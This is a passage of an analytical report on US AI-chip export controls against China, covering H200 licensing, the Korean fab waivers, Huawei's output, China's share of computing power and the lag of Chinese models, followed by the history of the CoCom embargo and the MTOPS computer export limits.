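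The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. The committee's report highlighted four Chinese companies, and Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing. The January rule bars sales to military users, but a company on the Pentagon's list is not automatically a military user under the export rules.

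The records are marked "Approved, not shipped", and other evidence also indicates that few chips shipped at first. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

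By then the Chinese government was the obstacle. Before BIS published the rule, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had complained that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). China set up its own case-by-case import licensing. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States had apparently licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, and that most of them had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. With ten approved buyers, the total is up to a million chips, roughly in line with the House figure.

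Few destinations for the chips meet both governments' conditions. The January rule covers only users located in China or Macau, so ByteDance could not lawfully use it to send its H200s to a data center in Malaysia. Hong Kong meets both governments' conditions, because American export law treats it as part of China while Chinese customs does not treat it as the mainland. That may be why, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne cites, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November, waiting for permission to enter the mainland.

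The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. On 17 November, the company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter ended 25 October. At about $27,000 each, the price Reuters reported at the end of 2025, that is roughly 89,000 chips, while 600,000 would have cost about $16 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales or the Hong Kong figure is too high. A tariff on $2.4 billion would raise at most about $600 million.

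On the same day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Reuters' *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled in a spy scandal* (2026) reports that Huang had resigned five days earlier during a controversy over Nvidia's business in China, which intensified the argument in Washington about selling there at all. The January policy apparently still stands. BIS released its remote-access rule shortly before Kress spoke, and its summary of that rule does not mention withdrawing the policy.

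### Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China

While BIS was loosening the chip controls, it tightened an exception for foreign chipmakers. Samsung makes NAND storage in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. All three factories rely on American equipment. BIS gave the two Korean companies a one-year waiver in October 2022 and open-ended permission a year later, so their suppliers could ship approved tools without separate licenses.

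In August 2025 the Commerce Department revoked the permissions, effective at the end of the year, calling them a "Biden-era loophole", although BIS had granted them deliberately to keep two allied companies running. The South Korean government and both companies had wanted the permissions to continue.

Annual licenses replaced the permissions. They let suppliers ship certain equipment up to fixed quantities, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The department said it would license what the factories needed to keep operating, but not upgrades or additional capacity.

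Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading their Chinese NAND plants anyway, and both are raising equipment spending there through 2027, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026). Samsung says it is doing so in close contact with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). Either BIS interprets "upgrade" narrowly or the companies are buying some tools from suppliers that don't need the bureau's permission.

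SK Hynix is also offering to invest in the United States in return for an exception. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, wants to build two NAND plants in New York for about $45 billion, and argues that it needs the income from a larger Dalian factory to pay for them. AsiaOne reports that its executives have met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August 2026. Lutnick and Kessler seemed enthusiastic about the New York plants, but in late October Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to expand or upgrade production in China. By early November the department had neither granted nor formally refused the license.

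### How far each control has come back

The following table compares the controls on six dimensions. "Peak" means the strictest version BIS issued, even if it never enforced it.

| Dimension | Late 2022 | Peak | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Presumption of denial for China if both computing power and link speed exceed the limits | April to July 2025: TPP and density limits, plus the H20 letter | Same license requirements, but case-by-case review up to roughly the MI325X's performance |
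| Equipment | Eleven listed types of machine, plus a control on supplying advanced fabs | December 2024: 24 more types, with reach over foreign-made tools. May to July 2025: nearly all design software | December 2024 controls remain; software letters withdrawn; Korean fabs on annual licenses |
| Memory | No separate control on high-bandwidth memory | December 2024 and January 2025: high-bandwidth memory and a wider definition of advanced DRAM | No general relaxation |
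| Companies | Listed names only; 28 organizations cut off from many foreign suppliers | September to November 2025: subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies | Listed names only, but a much longer list; ownership test suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Countries | China | January to May 2025: worldwide licensing, never enforced | Three groups of countries of concern and five more countries |
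| Remote access | None for rented computing power | November 2026 | Data centers providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries |

The controls clearly cover fewer companies than before, at least until January. They cover fewer countries only in comparison with a rule that BIS never enforced. The controls on equipment and memory remain in place, except for those on design software. According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials asked for relief from the controls on high-bandwidth memory in August 2025 as part of a trade deal and did not get it. But each H200 contains six stacks of this memory, so the chip licenses let China obtain some of it inside finished chips.

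Chips are the hardest area to judge. For much of 2023, a Chinese company could buy an H800 without a license, and that chip had all the computing power of the H100, then Nvidia's best processor. In late 2026, a Chinese company needs permission from two governments to buy an H200, which has about a quarter of the TPP of a GB300. By this comparison, the gap between the chips China can buy and the best available has grown. But the H200 is better than the H100, which BIS blocked China from buying in 2022, so in absolute terms the controls on finished processors have loosened.

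### Did bargaining break the ratchet?

The case that the widening of controls went into reverse rests mainly on China's use of a more effective threat. China had already banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, a day after BIS's largest set of equipment controls, and BIS answered with more controls in January 2025. The rare-earth licensing that China began in April 2025 hurt much more, because car factories started running short of magnets within weeks. From then on, the United States withdrew or suspended some restriction in each major round of talks. A president willing to trade controls for minerals, tariffs or a share of revenue can loosen them whenever the terms are acceptable.

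The opposing view is that most of the legal structure remains. The H20 and H200 still need licenses, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can resume refusing them by issuing another final rule, without seeking comment first. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies abroad as "fully in force" despite the dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster finds that, despite the reversals, "the long-term trend line is clear". In its November 2026 rule, BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

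The controls were all new when they were loosened or suspended, which supports this second view. The software letters and the Affiliates Rule had each been in force for about six weeks, the H20 letter for three months, and the AI Diffusion Rule not at all. Companies and officials had hardly adjusted to any of them. Officials had also written some of them during a negotiation, which gives a government a reason to widen its controls before talks to have something to concede.

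The H200 decision doesn't fit that explanation. It lifted a presumption of denial that had stood since October 2022, without any announced Chinese concession. The chips it covered were more powerful than those the original rule was written to stop. The decision refutes the idea of a ratchet if that means China's lawful access to chips cannot increase. Few chips arrived because Beijing was turning them away, so the low number doesn't support the idea.

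Since 2025 BIS has continued to require licenses for more transactions, but it less often presumes that it will refuse them. Its newest extension, the data center control of November 2026, also provides for case-by-case review. This gives far more discretion to whoever runs the department, who can approve 879,000 chips in six months or none. Although BIS can restore the presumption of denial in a day, it cannot recall the H200s already running in Chinese data centers.

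## What the wider controls achieved and what they cost

GAO reviewed how BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 chip rules and how companies coped with them, but not whether the rules worked. Most evidence on results comes from private researchers, who estimate how many AI processors China makes and buys. China clearly has much less computing power than the United States and makes few good AI chips. It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused, and harder still to attribute any of it to a particular round.

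### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimated Huawei's 2026 output from its supplies of memory. It worked out how many Ascend processors each source of memory could support, then converted them into "H100-equivalents" according to their TPP. The table reproduces that conversion by dividing each chip's TPP (12,480 for the 910C, 8,000 for the newer Ascend 950) by the H100's 15,832:

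| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the December 2024 control or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of that, or 6 percent at the favorable end of the estimate's range.

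About 43 percent of Huawei's new computing power relies on foreign HBM, and only 14 percent on Chinese HBM. The Chinese figure may be an overestimate, because Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming a source. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026.

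Logic dies are the second limit. Measured by TPP, the Ascend 950 is weaker than the 910C it follows, although Epoch AI calls it Huawei's most powerful chip. Huawei shrank the two dies in each processor from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. Epoch AI thinks it did this to improve yield, the share of dies that work, because TSMC made many of the 910C's dies and Huawei now depends much more on SMIC. In the simplest model:

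yield = e<sup>−(die area × defects per unit of area)</sup>

At a hypothetical rate of one defect per 400 square millimetres, 37 percent of the smaller dies on SMIC's wafers would work, but only 19 percent of the larger ones.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI attributes the gap to China's lack of advanced lithography machines and doubts that Chinese companies will make their own before 2030.

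Epoch AI also projects that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined advantage of almost 200 to one. For 2028 it projects 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, or about 100 to one. In this projection, the memory shortage eases as the Chinese company CXMT expands its HBM production, and the weakness of Huawei's chips matters more. BIS left CXMT off the Entity List in December 2024, in the same round of controls that restricted HBM.

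These figures measure theoretical computing power. The gap is smaller for generating text, where memory speed matters more. The two chips deliver the same memory bandwidth per dollar, assuming a price of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

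### China's share of the world's computing power

Estimates of China's share differ mainly because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Leading AI chips owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | AI computing power that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | About 10% |
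| ChinaTalk | Computing power that Chinese users have access to, including smuggled chips and rentals | About 12.5% |

The lowest estimate of China's share comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which combines estimates of chip sales with company accounts and analysts' estimates of who bought the chips. It also finds that China's share has fallen over time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the middle estimate, relying on customs records, and puts the American share at 72 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the highest, about 2.5 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million worldwide.

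A country's share of new AI chips can fall even while its purchases grow quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a country has to buy about 2.5 times as much computing power each year to keep its share.

Chinese AI firms' lower revenue is another reason China buys fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, they would probably have bought fewer than their American competitors, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

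### How far behind Chinese models are

The most careful published comparison is by CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI used a method from school testing to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks the models solved. A lead of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time.

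DeepSeek's own tests put the lag at about two months. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 solved 74 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the unpublished ones deserve more weight. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results.

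Other estimates are lower. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about four months behind closed ones in September, but did not report Chinese models separately. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap can be much wider in particular skills. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a British and American government assessment in July, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent.

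China has about a seventh as much computing power as is located in the United States, and its models are three to eight months behind. That is a small lag for such a large difference in resources. The lag is a poor measure of what the chip controls do, because Chinese developers can rent chips abroad and learn from published research. Without the controls, there might also be no lag.

### DeepSeek and the delay before a control bites

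DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on H800 chips. If the company obtained them legally, it did so before BIS restricted them in October 2023. The model is therefore mainly evidence of the gap in the 2022 thresholds, and it provides very little evidence about the 2023 rule that closed that gap, although many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed.

A ban on sales works slowly because it leaves existing chips in place. A developer can keep training on the chips it has until its next model needs more. If global sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the ratio of a fixed stock of chips to quarterly sales falls to about a sixth of its original value within two years. By that estimate, the October 2023 round should have started to constrain developers in 2025.

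Later events fit that, though the evidence is thin. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributes the model's delay to Huawei's chips, and reports that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware.

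A shortage of chips may also have made DeepSeek's engineers better. SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese companies adapted, for example by processing many users' requests together and dividing the stages of answering a request among different machines. But developers with plenty of chips also have reason to save money, so it is unclear how many of these methods resulted from the controls.

### What each round changed

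For a year, the October 2022 round was the only one in force, so some of its early effects are fairly easy to identify. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that SMIC warned in February 2023 of a delay of one or two quarters at a new $7.6 billion plant because of trouble getting key equipment. The memory maker YMTC was laying off a tenth of its staff. BIS had also put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, which makes the layoffs harder to attribute to the October round.

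The clearest effect of a later round was on memory. Huawei designed the 950PR around memory that is too slow for the best AI chips, and Epoch AI connects this choice to Huawei's limited access to HBM. The obvious explanation for that limited access is the December 2024 control, along with Chinese makers' slow start on HBM. BIS's delay in imposing the control helped Huawei. Without foreign HBM, Huawei's 2026 output in the table would fall from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 500,000.

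The smaller logic dies probably result from the loss of TSMC's supply in late 2024, a loss that the January 2025 foundry rule was meant to make permanent. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in H20 exports that began with the April letter. China prolonged the pause by discouraging H20 purchases from July.

None of these rounds alone explains the low density of SMIC's chips. The most important equipment restriction, the Dutch block on EUV machines, predates all of them. The 2023 and 2024 additions may have raised SMIC's costs or lowered its yields, but SMIC publishes too little data to tell.

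Researchers cannot use the available evidence to separate each round's effect on China's share of computing power or on the gap between US and Chinese models. There is no comparable country without controls to measure China against. Stockpiling also distorts before-and-after comparisons, because buyers who had stockpiled would have bought less afterwards even if the rule had no other effect.

### Lost sales

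*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the best-known study of the cost to American companies. It compares the share prices of American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls, after the announcement, with what the wider market's movements would predict. Affected suppliers lost a total of $130 billion in market value. They also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not restricted, and the study found no sign that they replaced lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

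The $130 billion figure does not measure the cost of the chip rules. The study looks at restrictions on particular customers, and share prices reflect investors' guesses about future profits, including fears of restrictions that may never come. Adding the figure to companies' lost sales would also be double counting.

Company estimates are easier to tie to a particular round of controls, but they often turn out wrong. Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, warned in October 2022 that the new rule would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales in 2023. Chinese orders for permitted tools then surged, and China provided 48 percent of Lam's revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2023. Applied Materials, its larger competitor, expected the Affiliates Rule to cost it about $600 million in the 2026 fiscal year, but Washington suspended the rule within weeks.

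Nvidia's losses from the controls depended on whether it could sell the chips outside China. Its total revenue rose from $27 billion to $130.5 billion in the two financial years after the first round, because customers outside China bought every H100 it could supply. The H20 had no buyers there, so the April 2025 letter left Nvidia with unsold stock.

CSIS argues that American chip companies pay for their research out of sales, so losing the largest market for many of them could eventually weaken their technology. This is a real risk for equipment makers, but it has been hard to see at Nvidia, whose sales grew almost fivefold over those two years.

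### Who replaced the American suppliers

Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, writes that the two Chinese companies are set to dominate the country's AI server chip market. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

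*Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, shows even faster growth, from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That quarter alone would be 63 percent of the yearly total reported by the Financial Times, so at least one figure is doubtful.

Chinese buyers are paying more for AI chips, though the controls are at most part of the reason. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (September 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent. It attributed the increase to the rising cost of memory from the world's big manufacturers, which is high for everyone.

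Beijing has also pushed American suppliers out directly. In May 2023 it barred critical infrastructure operators from buying products from Micron, the American memory maker. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese companies. Foreign competitors also gained when manufacturers redesigned their products to avoid American parts.

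### Minerals and allies

China first used mineral export controls to respond to the chip controls in July 2023, when it imposed license requirements on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The Dutch government had published its rule on DUV machines days earlier. In November 2024, the US Geological Survey estimated that a total ban on exports of the two metals would reduce US GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. China banned their sale to the United States the following month.

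The rare-earth licensing of April 2025 did far more damage, but China introduced it in response to tariffs. Only the metals restrictions and, to some extent, the October 2025 package can be attributed to the chip controls. Still, if Lutnick is right that the H20's return was part of the deal on magnets, the rare-earth restrictions also led Washington to relax part of the chip controls.

Epoch AI estimates that China, in turn, is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

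There is no dollar figure for the cost of friction with allies, but interviewees told GAO that poor coordination hurt American equipment makers more than American chip designers. An American equipment maker may have a Japanese or Dutch competitor under looser rules, while many of the leading chip designers are American.

### Compliance and the load on BIS

GAO analyzed 145 public comments on the rules and interviewed four chip companies, two industry associations and an outside lawyer. It sorted the complaints into ten categories, including complexity, cost and too little time to prepare. Companies had hired staff and lawyers to interpret the rules, and some had stopped exporting until they understood them. One company with a plant in China struggled to make its suppliers understand what they could still ship. GAO did not estimate the dollar cost of these problems, and its interviewees did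 not agree on which was the worst.

Several of these burdens grow with every round of rules, even a small one, because each supplier has to read the new text and may interpret it differently. BIS tried to help by publishing answers to common questions, holding seminars and creating license exceptions. Companies noticed some improvement but wanted quicker answers and a chance to comment before rules took effect.

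The rules also strained BIS. In October 2024, it had still not finished reviewing the comments on its October 2023 rules and was already preparing the next round of rules. The notification procedure for less powerful chips added little to its workload, with only 66 applications since October 2023. In the summer of 2025, Reuters reported that BIS had its longest licensing backlog in more than 30 years.

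BIS had a budget of $191 million in both 2024 and 2025, and Congress raised it to $235 million for 2026. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case allegedly bought servers worth 13 times the 2025 budget. For years, BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The November 2026 rule adds five countries and requires officials to judge how data centers use their chips, which takes more expertise than checking whether a shipment arrived.

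### Tight controls or faster substitution?

Supporters of strict controls believe the policy was sound but that delay and gaps wasted much of its effect. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain. Nvidia's lead is growing by several measures, according to the Tom's Hardware summary of his report, *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*. Huawei's best recent chips support the view that delay and gaps weakened the controls, since they combined Taiwanese dies with Korean memory that a tighter policy would have kept from the company.

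Critics reply that each expansion of the controls gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips. Epoch AI, which is not a critic of the controls, describes how this could work in software. The controls push more work onto Ascend chips, developers find the faults, Huawei fixes them, and the chips become more attractive to the next customer. Few Chinese companies would have put up with those faults if they could have bought H100s.

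IFP rejects the substitution argument. It says keeping Nvidia out does not give Huawei the market, because the equipment controls limit Huawei's production and it cannot meet demand. It also says Beijing would protect its own chipmakers anyway, which is supported by China's founding of its main chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first round of controls. But a government can want substitution for years without persuading companies to accept worse products, and the controls cut off their access to better foreign ones.

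Huawei's production in 2027 and 2028 should help show whether restricting memory works. Epoch AI projects that Chinese HBM alone will support about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If Huawei ships far more than that without large-scale smuggling, China is replacing foreign HBM faster than supporters of the controls expect. If Huawei's output of HBM-based chips drops once the foreign stockpile is gone, supporters will have good evidence that the restrictions work and that BIS should have imposed them in 2022.

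A second test is to compare restricted products with similar unrestricted ones. If the controls speed up substitution, Chinese companies should progress fastest where the restrictions are tightest. The evidence from memory chips so far suggests the opposite. CXMT and YMTC had a record year in 2026 while Chinese HBM remained scarce, although HBM is also much harder to make.

The H200 could provide a third test of whether access to American chips slows China's switch to domestic chips. If it does, companies that receive H200s should order fewer Ascends than similar companies that don't. Beijing has let in too few H200s to tell, and its reluctance supports IFP's claim that American sales would change little.

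The dates of investment decisions also matter. A factory that CXMT planned before December 2024 cannot be a response to that month's rule, but a sudden increase in investment afterwards might be. Evidence of such a response takes years to appear, whereas buyers feel the loss of a banned chip immediately. Data from 2026 will therefore make the controls look better than later data would if the critics are right about 2030.

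## Earlier technology controls that grew and shrank

The chip controls are only four years old, so studying technology denial over decades requires an older example. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies decided through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) what their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's controls expanded in the early 1950s and again around 1980, and members cut them back both times.

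### How CoCom listed goods

CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not enforce its decisions, which members carried out under their own laws. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress, calls it doubtful that the founders ever put their agreement in writing. Secrecy suited European governments whose voters or courts might have objected to an open embargo. By 1989 the group had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

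CoCom members kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear goods and one for industrial goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. They argued mostly about the industrial list. Members could sell its embargoed items only if CoCom granted an exception. They could sell some other items up to a fixed quantity, and the rest in any quantity if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

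Every three or four years, member governments proposed additions to the control list and deletions from it, exchanged counterproposals and settled the list in two rounds. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that every decision required consensus, meaning that no member dissented. One government could therefore block a new restriction or the removal of an old one.

Exceptions also needed consensus, and delegates considered them weekly in Paris. They refused very few. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, CoCom approved 836 and rejected 31, and the rest were withdrawn or still pending. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 rejected requests. Yet from 1971 to 1975 it had submitted almost half of the approved requests, because many concerned computers, for which American companies were often the preferred or only supplier. The United States was also slow to answer other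 members' requests, and some Europeans suspected it of delaying their sales to help its own exporters.

### From 86 items to 285, and back to 118

The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces counts that two researchers, Cupitt and McIntyre, compiled from national lists and interviews:

| Date | Items on the embargo list | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | – |
| January 1952 | 285 | +199 |
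| March 1954 | 265 | −20 |
| August 1954 | 170 | −95 |
| March 1958 | 181 | +11 |
| July 1958 | 118 | −63 |
| August 1965 | 161 | +43 |
| March 1976 | 149 | −12 |

These counts are crude, since one item can cover a single alloy or a whole class of computers, but the swings are too large to result only from how items were counted. The list more than tripled in a little over two years, then lost 59 percent of its items by July 1958.

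The Korean War explains much of the growth in controls, and US aid to Western Europe also contributed. In 1949 that aid came to $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. Under the Battle Act, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Communist bloc, but it never did. By 1955 the fighting in Korea had stopped, and the trade was worth more than the aid. European governments wanted to sell, and the United States had less to offer them for refusing.

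Controls on China varied even more. During the Korean War, CoCom members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. They dropped the difference in 1957, and in 1985 they set looser controls on China than on the Soviet Union.

The second expansion followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, American officials had begun to worry less about finished products than about the know-how for making them. A 1976 Pentagon report argued that even commercial computers should be controlled because using them improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. The Defense Department listed critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, and after the invasion Washington pressed its partners to restrict personal computers more tightly.

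It is unclear how much CoCom's own list grew as a result. Cupitt and McIntyre counted 149 items in 1976, and the industrial list had about 120 categories in 1990. The two figures may use different units, but they do not show growth. The expansion of the 1980s seems to have consisted mostly of stricter entries and of controls that the United States adopted alone.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1987 American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before. Investigators learned that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which ended up at a shipyard in Leningrad. More precisely cut propellers make less noise, so NATO had trouble tracking the submarines with its sensors. Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines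 arrived, so the sale does not explain all of the improvement.

Toshiba had turned the Soviets down at first. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment. The French government's excuse was that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

Congress punished the companies by banning imports from Toshiba Machine and a Kongsberg trading subsidiary for three years. CoCom's members concentrated on enforcement, setting up a working group in January 1988 to bring every member's licensing and policing up to a common standard. In June 1990 they agreed to meet that standard in full by the following April, and at the same meeting they shortened the industrial list. In October 2023, by contrast, BIS responded to smuggling partly by requiring licenses for exports to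 more countries.

### The cuts of 1990 and 1991

President George H. W. Bush proposed in May 1990 to drop 30 of the 120 categories on the industrial list and reduce another 13, noting that goods such as personal computers were available worldwide. A British minister confirmed to Parliament that member countries had agreed to delete 30 items from 1 July and to write a shorter "core list" from scratch (Hansard, 1990). The trade publication Tech Monitor reported a larger cut, 38 of 116 categories, but the minister is the better source.

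The core list of 1991 halved the number of items still controlled, according to Tech Monitor. Together, the two rounds removed roughly two-thirds of the industrial list. The White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) record that controls ended on most of the computers the United States then exported. American researchers who visited Europe in 1990 found that officials there no longer expected a Warsaw Pact invasion, and that Germans in particular saw the East as a market (National Academies). CoCom closed in 1994.

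### Do control regimes always expand?

Lind and Mastanduno conclude from this history that a "small yard" grows, and that its growth weakens enforcement and encourages suppliers to defect. They give three reasons. First, civilian and military technology overlap, so officials keep finding military uses for ordinary goods. Second, governments use export controls in unrelated disputes, as Presidents Carter and Reagan did over the trial of a Soviet dissident and the crisis in Poland. Third, politicians attack any sale that later looks bad. When trucks from a Soviet plant with Western equipment turned up in Afghanistan, cautious officials learned that refusing a license was safer than granting one.

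All three pressures exist today, and a former Biden official quoted in the article described fighting "every day" to keep the yard small. But pressure to expand controls does not always lead to expansion. CoCom's list was shorter in 1976 than in 1952, and shorter still in 1991. The article says that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s because its members had settled on a narrow embargo, but it omits the 1954 and 1958 cuts that had narrowed it.

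That period supports the second half of the claim, that a shorter list is easier to enforce. The 1970s support the claim less well. The main evidence cited for weakening is the growth in exceptions, whose value rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, but the list did not grow in those years. Détente made governments more willing to approve sales, and computers, which were improving quickly, accounted for 63 percent of the value in 1977. As technology improves, a fixed technical limit catches more ordinary goods even if the list stays the same, and governments may have used exceptions to let those goods through.

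The Toshiba case is also weak evidence that long lists cause defection, because even a very short list would have included machines that could shape submarine propellers. Toshiba broke the rules because a competitor was doing so, which suggests uneven enforcement. The 1980s dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe is better evidence. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies working on the pipeline, and European governments told those companies to fulfil their contracts. The wider control led to open defiance and then to a US retreat, when Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

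The paper questions whether CoCom achieved much. It cites a Pentagon calculation that theft and smuggling cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. It argues that the Soviet Union stayed behind mainly because its planned economy could not make good use of what it acquired. This is evidence about whether technology controls work, but not much evidence about whether they have to keep expanding.

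### Computer limits that rose a thousandfold

The strongest counterexample began as CoCom was closing. The United States still required licenses for powerful computers going to countries such as China and Russia, and it measured their power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). These are the limits above which exporters needed a license. From 1996 onward, they are the ones for the group of countries that included China, Russia and India:

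| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| In force in 1993 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The figures up to 1996 come from a GAO official's congressional testimony, *Export Controls* (Johnson 1998), and the 1999 figures come from *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (Clinton 1999). The February 2000 step comes from *Export Controls* (Johnson 2000), the next two from the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002), and the last from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

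The limit rose almost a thousandfold, while the fastest computer in the TOP500 ranking became only about 120 times faster between June 1993 and November 2001. This suggests that the controls covered less, even allowing for improvements in computers. License applications for these computers fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in 1997. By 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and approved all but one.

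#### Why the limits rose

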